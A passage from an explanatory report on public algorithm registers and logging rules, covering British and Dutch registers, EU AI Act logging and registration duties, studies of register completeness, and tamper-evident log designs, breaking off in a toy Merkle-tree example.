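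The slow start drew criticism. In early 2025 an opinion article in Computer Weekly, *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, complained that departments had spent years experimenting with algorithms in private and that there was still little meaningful transparency. MPs repeatedly asked ministers what the government was using, but the answers were not always reliable. In November 2025 Murray told Parliament that there were "over 36" records, which was true but well below the 59 his department had announced in May.

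By then the government had committed to publishing records, by the end of 2025, for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that departments met this deadline. *Designing transparency for government AI* confirms this and puts the total in early 2026 at 125 records. The *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which the private company Tesseract Academy compiled from GOV.UK, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies. The count is undated, but the higher figure suggests that it is the latest.

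The commitment did not cover tools that departments adopted after March 2025, or older ones they had failed to identify by then. It also left out arm's-length bodies, although the mandatory policy covers many of them and they do much of the state's work with the public, such as running prisons. The Government Digital Service did not begin a campaign to help public bodies map their tools until July 2025. Some had already published details of their tools, including the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which uses an algorithm to decide which vehicle-testing garages to inspect first.

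The government does not count its AI tools, and the commitment excluded many bodies, so it is hard to accept the Government Digital Service's description of the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public trust.

The Dutch register has more than ten times as many entries as the British one, even though taking part is voluntary. The comparison is partly unfair, because many Dutch entries come from municipalities and many cover minor tools. But the Dutch register's high-risk and impactful algorithms alone outnumber the British records by about five to one. Political pressure and a broad scope seem to have produced more entries in the Netherlands than a formal requirement has in Britain.

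### The Public Law Project's independent register

The Public Law Project launched the Tracking Automated Government register in February 2023, without waiting for departments to describe their own tools (*The Tracking Automated Government register*, 2023). The register grew from 41 tools to 55 by October, including some used by police forces, the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and several councils. Entries cover how a tool works, what factors it relies on and whether it may affect some groups more than others. They also note where the public body has not assessed the effects on privacy or equality, which a department might not disclose in its own record.

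The charity depended heavily on freedom of information requests. Shawn Mach, an administrator of the welfare-rights forum rightsnet, posted its figures for August 2024, when the register still had 55 tools. For 46 of them (83.6%), the charity had either learned of the tool through a request or needed one to understand it properly. It rated transparency as low for 38 tools, medium for 16 and high for one.

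Seven of the 55 tools belonged to the Department for Work and Pensions. They included trials of programs to detect fraud and error in claims involving housing, savings, self-employment and whether a claimant lived with a partner. The government's official repository had no record from the department at the time, or for another six months.

In June 2026 *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reported that two Home Office tools were missing from the official repository. One summarises interviews with asylum seekers, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in different countries. Both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the pilot evaluations, 9% of the interview summaries were too flawed to use, and 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' output.

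The Open Rights Group wants the government to suspend both tools, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check whether a record exists. The interview tool, at least, seems to need a record under the December 2024 policy, because it summarises what people have told the state for officials who will decide their cases. The end-of-2025 commitment may not have covered it. The Home Office fully introduced the search tool in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026, both after the March 2025 cut-off, although pilots also need records. The Home Office may be late, or it may have decided that the tools are out of scope or exempt, and the repository doesn't show which.

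## What must be logged and registered under the EU AI Act?

Officials write the descriptions in the Dutch and British registers. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, also requires certain systems to record events automatically. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, for most duties, a breach can bring a company a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies.

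The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main rules for government systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. It also shortened one of the registration forms but did not change the articles on logging.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. In the invented housing benefit check, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city's own programmers had built the check, the city would be both.

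### Which systems need a log?

The duties to log and register apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, education, decisions about benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems that matter for gradual capture would come under Annex III.

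These requirements apply only to programs that count as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that produces a score between 0 and 1, like the scores in the benefit check. If the supplier had used it, the city might not have to keep a log or register anything. The Commission also concedes in the guidelines that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible, so an agency that doesn't want to register a scoring tool could argue that the tool isn't AI.

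The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including a police force or a private contractor, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A government that wanted to watch its opponents could therefore call the work national security and keep no logs under the Act. If the police also use the system against ordinary crime, the Act still covers that use, but someone would have to know about the system before they could challenge the national security label.

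### What the log must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the basic rule. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
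- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

The Act states these purposes but, for most systems, does not list the events that a log must contain. For example, it does not explicitly require a log to record who changed a setting. Whether the log would have to show that someone lowered the benefit check's threshold depends partly on what counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A supplier that builds in an adjustable threshold has presumably foreseen that customers will adjust it. Lowering the threshold might still be relevant for monitoring the system, but a supplier could reasonably disagree.

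The rule works better for the third sign of capture, a change of purpose. If the city began using the benefit check on people who wanted to hold a demonstration, it would alter the system's intended purpose, and the log should help identify the change. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties, if the system is still high-risk after the change. The city would then have to write its own technical documentation and register the system again. But if the new use were not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the city would not have these duties.

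Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record, and other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs it generates. No article explicitly requires deployers to leave logging switched on, but they must follow the provider's instructions, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 12 also does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

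### A sample entry for a biometric search

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Here Article 12 sets a minimum for what the system must be able to record. Suppose that the police search for a face from a recording of a demonstration. An entry that meets the minimum might be:

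| What the Act requires | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Start of use | 12 May 2028, 14:02:10 |
| End of use | 12 May 2028, 14:09:45 |
| Reference database | Police custody photographs |
| Input that led to a match | Face image from camera 17, file 5531 |
| People who verified the result | Officers 4471 and 3092 |

An investigator could learn from this entry when the police used the system and which database they searched. The investigator could also look at the face and question the two officers. If the log is intact, the police could not plausibly deny that the search took place.

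But the investigator could not learn who asked for the search or why, because the minimum doesn't include a case number or the name of the person who started it. It also doesn't include whom the system matched to the face, or how similar the two images had to be. The system only has to record the inputs that led to a match, so if officers had run 300 faces from the crowd and found one match, the required entry could look just like a search for a single suspect. A provider can build a more detailed log, and a careful police force would probably want one.

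The last row may also be empty. Normally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In a country with such a waiver, the log might name one officer or none.

Other documents could fill some of the gaps. The Act requires the police to document each search of recorded material in the relevant police file. They must show the file on request to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) or the data protection authority, though they may leave out sensitive operational data. When they look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. An investigator could compare the log with the police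 files and the authorisations, and ask the police to explain any logged search that has no file.

However, the police do not need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to an offence. This exception may often cover putting a name to an unknown face in a crowd. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, but if one protester has broken a window, the police can link a search to that offence.

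If authorisation is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. This protects the person they were looking for, but it may also remove the image that would show an investigator who that person was. The court or authority that made the decision should still have records of the request and the refusal.

### The missing standards

A good technical standard could settle many of these questions, for example by listing the events that every log should contain. ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which their European counterparts plan to adopt. A European standard becomes "harmonised" when the EU publishes a reference to it in its official journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the rules it covers, though providers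 may still choose another method.

The standards for high-risk systems are late, and the European Union gave this as one of its reasons for postponing the rules in July 2026. Without a harmonised standard, each provider decides which events are relevant. It must at least write down how it intends to meet the requirements, so a regulator could see its reasoning.

The Commission must also publish guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, and on the duties of deployers. By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after selling them, with a template for a monitoring plan. This guidance could affect what providers log, because monitoring is one of the purposes of logging in Article 12. Providers would have only three months to adapt before the first rules apply.

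### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A regulator might therefore argue that a benefits office should keep its logs for as long as people can appeal. But other laws can change the minimum, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law, which may require an agency to delete personal data sooner.

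For the benefit check, this means the log entry for the threshold change on the evening of 3 March could lawfully be deleted in early September. An investigator looking for a change spread over several years would need logs that the Act does not guarantee.

Agencies must keep only the logs "under their control", so an agency may have nothing to keep if a system runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier holds the only log. This would be a problem if the state had come to depend on that supplier, the fifth sign of capture, because the supplier would also hold much of the evidence.

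Documents last much longer. Under Article 18 the provider must keep the following for ten years:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of its quality management system, which includes its procedures for managing modifications and the responsibilities of its managers and staff
- documents on any changes that outside assessors approved, and the assessors' decisions
- its declaration that the system complies with EU law.

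An investigator could use these documents to reconstruct how the provider designed the system and who in the company was responsible for changing it. This would help detect the second sign of capture, the concentration of control in fewer hands, but only on the provider's side. If the city bought the benefit check, the provider's documents would not show which city official held the account admin-02.

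The ten years begin when the provider puts the system on the market or into service. Governments are known for keeping old software, so an agency might still be running a system after its provider has lawfully thrown the documentation away. If the provider goes bankrupt, each member state decides how the documents remain available.

### Who may read the logs and documents

A competent national authority, such as the market surveillance authority, can make a reasoned request for a provider's documents and the logs the provider controls. The authority must keep what it receives confidential. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities, but the article on deployers' obligations does not mention access to logs as explicitly.

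National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents. Since the Omnibus, they make their requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which must give them access "without undue delay" and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The EU presented this as a clarification that would improve cooperation, and it may help a small equality body that has little experience with software companies. But it also makes the body more dependent on one regulator, which could delay requests if a government had gained influence over it. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to go directly to an agency or company.

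The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most general AI models. With certain exceptions, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data and documents. Such an order could stop a provider from deleting logs after six months, but only if the AI Office already suspected a problem. The AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after a breach ends, but the evidence may well be gone long before then.

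The AI Office has the advantage of being based outside the country whose government might be undergoing capture. However, its exclusive powers do not cover public bodies that merely use a company's system, systems that police and border authorities provide themselves, or systems for the administration of justice. National authorities supervise all of these.

The Act gives the public no right to read the logs or the full technical documentation, but it does give people some rights over their own cases. If an Annex III system makes or helps to make a decision about someone, the deployer must inform that person, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. According to Eduverse, people can complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain explanations of individual decisions based on such systems. An applicant for housing benefit might therefore learn why an investigator examined her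 claim. She could not find out from the log that thousands of other people had been treated differently after a change late one evening, but if enough of them complained, the authority might decide to look into it.

### The EU database

Article 71 provides for a database of Annex III systems, most of it open to the public. Under Article 49, the provider registers itself and its system before selling the system or putting it into service. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, its status and the countries where it is available. A public authority that deploys the system then registers itself, selects the system and registers its own use. Private deployers generally don't have to register.

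This partly answers the Dutch data protection authority's objection that the database is organised around products. The database will also show which public authorities use a product, at least in the areas open to the public. But a deployer's entry contains much less than a British record. Apart from contact details and a link to the provider's entry, it mainly summarises the authority's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

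The assessment of fundamental rights is more informative than its summary. A public body must complete it before first using a high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. It describes the process in which the body will use the system, how often and for how long, how people will oversee the system and which groups it may affect. The body sends the results to the market surveillance authority and must update them if any of these details change. If the city stopped asking investigators to review the benefit check's selections, it would have to revise its description of human oversight, so an honest city would record the first sign of capture. The Omnibus lets authorities refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating them, which saves work but could make the document harder to follow.

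A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database, and must inform the provider or distributor. This rule gives agencies a reason to check their suppliers' registration, and Britain has nothing quite like it. Registration must also come before use, as Cath and Jansen wanted, but the Act sets no waiting period, so an agency could register a system one day and start using it the next.

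Not all entries are public. The European Commission's *Article 49* sets out separate arrangements for several areas of government:

| Area of use | Where the system is registered | Who can see the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, education, courts | Public part of the EU database | Anyone |
| Policing, migration, asylum, border control | Secure, non-public part of the EU database | The Commission and certain national authorities |
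| Critical infrastructure | National level | Not specified in Article 49 |
| Exclusively military, defence or national security | Nowhere under the Act | Nobody |

The public part of the register should include systems that help judges apply the law. This would give researchers some data on the role of AI in legal processes, one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues suggested.

Entries in the non-public part are also shorter. They omit the description of a system's data and operating logic, and the deployer's summaries of its impact assessments. Authorities with access will see which police force uses which product and what the product is for, but will have to ask for anything more. Outsiders will not know that an entry exists. Registration will therefore not resolve Cath and Jansen's old complaint that the public registers leave out the police.

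### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

A system in one of the areas listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A tool that only sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into service. National authorities can ask to see this documentation.

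The Act requires providers to register these systems too. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in the Omnibus. Without it, the public would have had no way of knowing that a provider had exempted its own product. The final law kept the requirement on the grounds that registration was still crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But it removed from the form the provider's short summary of why the system was not high-risk and the list of countries where the system was available.

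The public will still see the system's name and purpose and which of the legal conditions the provider relies on. A journalist who thinks that the description sounds dangerous can alert a regulator. But the provider no longer has to explain its reasoning in public. Nor will the journalist know where to look for the system, because public authorities register only their use of high-risk systems and the form no longer lists the countries. (The amendment was also a little careless. Article 49 still instructs providers in policing and migration to fill in the deleted item on countries.)

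A provider that wrongly judges its system to be harmless avoids both the logging rules and full registration. This mistake is therefore more serious under the Act than in the Dutch register, where choosing the wrong category affects only what an agency publishes.

### When the rules begin to apply

Under the Omnibus, the Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. These dates cover the logging requirements, the six-month and ten-year retention periods, and the duties of deployers.

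The start date for registration is less clear. Article 49, which requires registration, is in Section 5 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3. Read literally, the Act has therefore required registration since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and Section 3 bans public authorities from using unregistered ones. It makes little sense to register high-risk systems before the rules for classifying them apply, so most providers and agencies will probably wait until December 2027.

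The database may not have been ready anyway. Peljto and colleagues, whose paper includes checks from May 2026, still described it as a future database, and it is unclear whether the Commission has opened it since. For now, an outsider would learn far more from the Dutch register.

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market or into service before the new rules apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lowering a threshold would probably not count as a significant design change, so an agency could adjust an old system repeatedly without having to comply sooner.

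The EU has also explained that this grace period applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If the supplier of the benefit check sold its first copy in November 2027, another city could buy the same product in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply, as long as the design stayed the same. Until then, the Act would not require that city or its supplier to keep the log.

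## How complete are government registers, and who uses them?

To calculate a register's coverage, researchers would need to know how many systems the government uses, which is what the register is supposed to reveal. They have therefore judged completeness indirectly, by counting the public bodies that take part, comparing different lists for the same country and looking for fields that agencies left blank. There are fewer studies of whether anyone reads the entries.

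### How many governments and agencies take part?

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Only 18% of them, about 24 countries, required disclosure of the algorithms that the government itself uses, the lowest result for any indicator in the index. By contrast, 58% had some law or policy on the transparency of AI in general. Adams and colleagues find this gap especially worrying because they also found credible evidence in 35 countries of government AI uses that they class as an unacceptable risk, such as mass surveillance.

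Even the 18% figure may be too favourable, because it counts rules and not the entries that agencies publish under them. Dutch agencies choose whether to take part in their country's register, although the Netherlands is one of the index's three model countries and Adams and colleagues describe the register as an inventory of "all government algorithms". Open State Foundation put the published share of impactful algorithms at 2%. That figure is rough, but the true share would have to be fifty times higher for the register to be complete.

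Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three said they required agencies to contribute to a repository, and another ten had a voluntary one.

Many public bodies are missing from existing registers. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that it had entries from only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may use no AI, but the register doesn't distinguish them from bodies that have not reported.

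Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms, according to Peljto and colleagues. Participation has since grown, and Digital Government counted more than 500 organisations in the register in April 2026. Ministries were also slow to register their algorithms, and had supplied only 4% of the entries by the end of 2024, according to Open State Foundation. The foundation blamed government bodies' lack of knowledge about their own algorithms and their habit of treating openness as a risk.

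Germany has no federal register. Peljto and colleagues count at least five federal and state initiatives that publish some information about AI systems, though one of these initiatives closed in December 2025. Reporting to the main platform is voluntary, and the same application sometimes appears on several platforms with different names or descriptions. A count of the entries could therefore include one system twice and miss another.

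### Comparing two lists of the same country's systems

If two lists cover the same country, a researcher can check how many systems appear on both. Das and Guha compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a catalogue of government technology across Europe. They first searched for entries with similar titles, organisations, dates and descriptions, and then reviewed each possible match by hand. Across all their comparisons, including some with a smaller international catalogue, they confirmed 81 of 490 possible matches. The European results were:

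| Country | Entries in national register | Entries in European catalogue | Confirmed in both | Share of catalogue entries also in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% |

Das and Guha found no confirmed match in the Dutch national register for 159 of the catalogue's 168 Dutch systems, even though the register is so large.

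They warn, however, that a system without a match may still be on the other list, because the lists use different languages, names and definitions, and one may count as a single system what the other splits into several. The lists also differ in how far along their systems are. Pilots make up about 41% of the European catalogue, while 91% of the Dutch register's entries are systems in operation, so some of the missing Dutch systems may be trials that never went further.

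The overlap between the two lists gives no usable estimate of the total number of systems, or of the share the register covers. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Their formula would put the Dutch total at 1,507 × 168 ÷ 9, or about 28,000 systems. But it works only if both lists are random samples of the same set of systems and every match between them is recognised, and neither condition holds. The comparison does show that a journalist who checked only the national register could easily miss a system that the government, or someone else, had already described in public.

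### Missing fields and blank fields

Even when a system is registered, its entry may contain little information. Das and Guha checked 17 registers and international catalogues for 23 kinds of field. Only the United States had a field for appeals. Only the Netherlands and the United States had fields for risks, only France and the Netherlands had fields for the legal basis, and only France and the United States had fields for outside evaluation.

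These counts look slightly too low, since the British template covers both appeals and risks. Das and Guha may have used summary data for Britain instead of the full records. Even counting Britain, hardly any register has a place for an agency to explain how to challenge a decision.

Someone whose benefit claim was rejected may not be able to find out from a register how to appeal. Argentina's register has only five of the 23 kinds of field, and none covers appeals, which is a structural omission. The American inventory has a field for appeals, but agencies often leave it blank, which is a reporting omission.

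The American inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but agencies filled in only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina and Singapore, with five and eight fields, filled in all of them. A ranking by completion rate would therefore put Argentina far above the United States, although the average American entry has between 11 and 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine entry. Across all the registers, 115 of 187 combinations of register and field were complete in every record, and 24 were less than half complete.

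None of the 23 kinds of field covers who may change a system's settings. Das and Guha left out fields found in only one source, so an individual register might still include this information. But registers in most places seem to have no field that would show the second sign of capture, a fall in the number of people who can change a system.

The mix of agencies in a register can also mislead. NASA supplied 14.6% of the American entries, more than any other body, and the top five agencies supplied 58.2%. This may mean that NASA uses a lot of AI, or that it reports its use carefully. Das and Guha advise against using such figures to measure how much AI each agency uses.

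The German audit found similar gaps by another method. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to the two main existing platforms. The largest gaps concerned risk assessments and the data used to train the systems. The checklist describes an ideal register that nobody has built, so any real platform would probably score badly on parts of it. Still, the missing items are ordinary information, and a reader who doesn't know which risks an agency considered can't easily tell whether it ignored one.

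### What Canada's entries leave out

The Canadian register contains 409 systems. Das and colleagues read every entry to see what information it gave the public about the technology, the organisation around it and the judgement left to staff. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Tools that only officials use can still affect the public, such as the border agency's search program that flags high-risk travellers and goods.

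That program draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The register has a field for such collections, so an outsider comparing several releases could see an agency adding more of them, which would be evidence of the fourth sign of capture (separate agencies joining their data). The register also names suppliers. Microsoft provided 46 systems, roughly three in ten of those that outside companies developed. A steady rise in that share would suggest the fifth sign, dependence on one supplier.

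The register gives no details about data for almost a quarter of the systems. Other entries mention only "internal documents" or data from SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing files. Das and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic silences" for the information about people and organisations that agencies tend to omit. Agencies rarely described how they train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. They also wrote little about how officials step in when a case doesn't fit. A reader would have trouble noticing the first sign of capture, the disappearance of human decision-makers, because the entries hardly describe what those people did.

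Some register entries are worded so vaguely that they could remain accurate after a major change to the system. According to its entry, the border agency's security screening program identifies "pre-determined areas of concern". If someone added political activity to those areas, that description would still be accurate.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decision-making that people might contest. That conclusion is partly interpretation. One researcher did the initial coding, and the team discussed disagreements but did not calculate how often its members agreed. They also studied descriptions of the systems rather than the systems, so an entry that omits training doesn't prove that staff receive none. Since 2019 Canadian agencies have had to assess the impact of their automated decision systems. Those assessments may contain some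 of what is missing from the register, but a reader would need to know they exist and look for them.

### Who reads the entries?

In early 2023 the Dutch interior ministry identified nine groups that might use its register, including citizens, journalists, regulators, scientists, politicians and companies (*Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, 2023). Researchers interviewed 50 people about what they needed. It would be hard to write one short entry for all nine groups, since a resident wants to know why she has to answer extra questions and a scientist wants the error rate.

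*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's algorithm register was supposed to inform. Auditors and academics have found that registers contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for citizens. Both have suggested writing them for regulators and campaign groups instead, who could act on citizens' behalf.

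The British government also consulted members of the public while developing its transparency standard, and learned that they might not actively look for this kind of information, according to the international Open Government Partnership. If few citizens look, specialists have to do most of the checking.

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reports that regulators and watchdog groups in the Netherlands, who would be expected to use the registers, did not find them useful either. She interviewed 27 people from these groups and from public bodies that publish entries, and analysed 33 policy documents. The public bodies were selective about what they disclosed. According to Peljto and colleagues, she also found that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

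Her interviews took place before much of the register's recent growth, but more entries would not necessarily satisfy these readers. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, studied municipal algorithms and found that municipalities often had no legal basis for using them. Impact assessments were sometimes missing or too thin. It was not always clear whether a municipality was using an algorithm to help residents or to enforce rules against them. This matters for the third sign of capture, a change of purpose, because an agency could move gradually from helping people to policing them without having to announce it.

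Bits of Freedom wants the government to make registration compulsory and wants municipalities to publish their assessments. It rejects the argument that publication would give away sensitive information. The Authority for Consumers and Markets, however, told Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because full details could undermine its oversight of companies. That concern is reasonable for details of how the authority selects companies to investigate, but weaker for a municipality's assessment of residents' rights, which officials could publish with a few sensitive passages removed.

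In March 2026, the British government tried to measure how well its published records increased public understanding and trust. According to the Government Digital Service, it did so by analysing the records. The progress report mentions "insights" for future policy but doesn't explain them. The method is also puzzling, because an analyst can judge from a record whether it is clear and complete, but would have to ask members of the public whether they had read it and whether they trusted the government more afterwards.

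### Eight people and a welfare tool

A study from Delft University of Technology shows how much informed readers can learn from one register entry and where they get stuck. De Troya and colleagues chose a program called Avola from the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality. Avola helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies rules that its makers derived from the law and that legal experts check, and it does not learn from data.

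The eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from campaign groups. Six of them attended the mapping workshops, where they received 11 questions and a large printed map of the system as the register described it. They added whatever was missing and marked what they didn't understand.

The researchers combined the six maps and analysed the result with a method from safety engineering, which studies accidents in industries such as aviation. They first listed the losses to prevent, such as refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it. Next they drew a diagram of who controls whom and who reports back to whom. They then looked for actions that could go wrong under bad conditions and built scenarios in which those actions led to a loss. The table compares the register entry with what the study added.

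| Subject | What a reader learns from the entry | What the participants and researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | A caseworker always has the final say | Caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice |
| Complaints | Residents can complain to the municipality | It is unclear how staff handle complaints, or whether anyone looks for patterns in them |
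| Assessments | The municipality has assessed privacy and fundamental rights | Readers can't tell who took part, what they found or which version of Avola they assessed |
| Further information | Anyone can make a freedom of information request | This is a high barrier for most residents, and it is unclear which department deals with requests |

In one scenario, the program Avola recommends refusing a resident's benefit because its information about her is out of date. The caseworker trusts the program because it seems merely to apply the law, and approves the refusal. When the resident complains, the municipality treats her complaint as an isolated case, so nobody asks the supplier to correct the fault, and the same thing happens to the next person. The scenario involves only honest mistakes, but the same weaknesses would help to hide a deliberate change to the rules.

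The municipality let the researchers read its assessment of fundamental rights, which the public could not see in the register. They found no evidence in it that Avola violated anyone's rights. But where the form called for error measures, the municipality had answered that errors were too marginal to quantify. An employee explained that the municipality lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly. The register recorded only "Yes" for the assessment, which was accurate but would have reassured readers more than the assessment justified.

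The ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps. They deal with individual residents and wanted to know how the system affected people rather than how its parts fitted together. One of them thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The campaigners asked more technical questions. The municipal employees explained that the aldermen, who are local politicians, had commissioned both Avola and the register, and use the risk assessments to decide whether to approve such systems. The aldermen therefore have some control over both the system and its public description, like the British officials who help to clear the records of their own tools.

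This was a small study of one tool, in a municipality willing to open its files, and its scenarios are possibilities that nobody has observed. The researchers also knew more than an ordinary reader of the register, since they had interviewed staff and read internal documents. But this strengthens their point about the register, because people with different kinds of knowledge found the hazards by questioning one another, and the register entry alone did not contain enough information for that.

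### What registration does inside an agency

Registers may do more good inside government than outside it. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration could have a disciplining effect on public bodies. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of her findings, officials who fill in an entry have to consider whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She calls the register "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that take part. Peljto and colleagues also cite six case studies of Dutch public organisations that had similar results.

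Two officials give much the same account as the independent research, though both have a professional interest in the register's success. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, told Digital Government that by being open about an algorithm "you push yourself as an organisation to stay critical". Suzie Kewal, head of AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, called registration a starting point for discussions about safeguards, including whether to stop using a system.

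The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and people may exaggerate how carefully they reflect on their work. A stronger test would be to count the systems that agencies changed or abandoned because they had to describe them. The Delft case is also a warning, because the municipality had filled in its entry and completed its assessment but still had no figure for Avola's errors.

This internal effect could also help against gradual capture, though its supporters don't mention this. Writing an entry involves more people with the system, such as the editor who fills in the form and the lawyer who checks the legal basis. Any of them might notice that the tool had acquired a new purpose, and could object or talk to a journalist. But this depends on officials who want to do the job properly. Where registration is voluntary, officials who were misusing a system could avoid this scrutiny by never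 starting an entry.

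## Can a log be trusted if the people it records control it?

The officials who run a government system usually control its log as well. In the invented housing benefit check, someone using the account admin-02 lowered the threshold late one evening, and the log recorded the change. If that person could also edit the log, they could delete the entry or replace the account name before an investigator saw it.

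A log can fail in four ways, and technology helps much more with some than with others:

| Failure | Example from the benefit check | What technology can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system never logs an event | Someone switches logging off before lowering the threshold | Little, unless another system refuses to act on events that are missing from the log |
| Someone alters an entry | "admin-02" becomes "admin-07" | Reveal the alteration, if an outsider holds evidence of the original |
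| Someone deletes entries | The line for 22:47 disappears | Reveal the deletion, on the same condition, but not recover the text |
| An accurate entry gives a false picture | The entry names admin-02, but five people share the password | Almost nothing |

A tamper-evident log is one in which an outsider can detect alterations and deletions. It does not stop anyone from making them.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

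Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a hash.

The simplest design is a hash chain. The program calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so the hash of the third entry also depends on the first two. If someone alters the third entry, its hash and all the later ones change. Anyone who saved the latest hash can repeat the calculation and see that the result no longer matches. But this is slow in a long log. To check one early entry among a million, a reader might have to recalculate nearly a million hashes.

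A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much faster. The program hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until only one hash is left, called the root.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version with two digits. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Suppose the benefit check's log has eight entries with the hashes 14, 83, 27, 62, 95, 38, 64 and 19, and the third is the change of threshold. The first pair gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 83 = 623, so its combined hash is 23. The table shows the whole tree, and what happens if someone alters the third entry so that its hash becomes 40:

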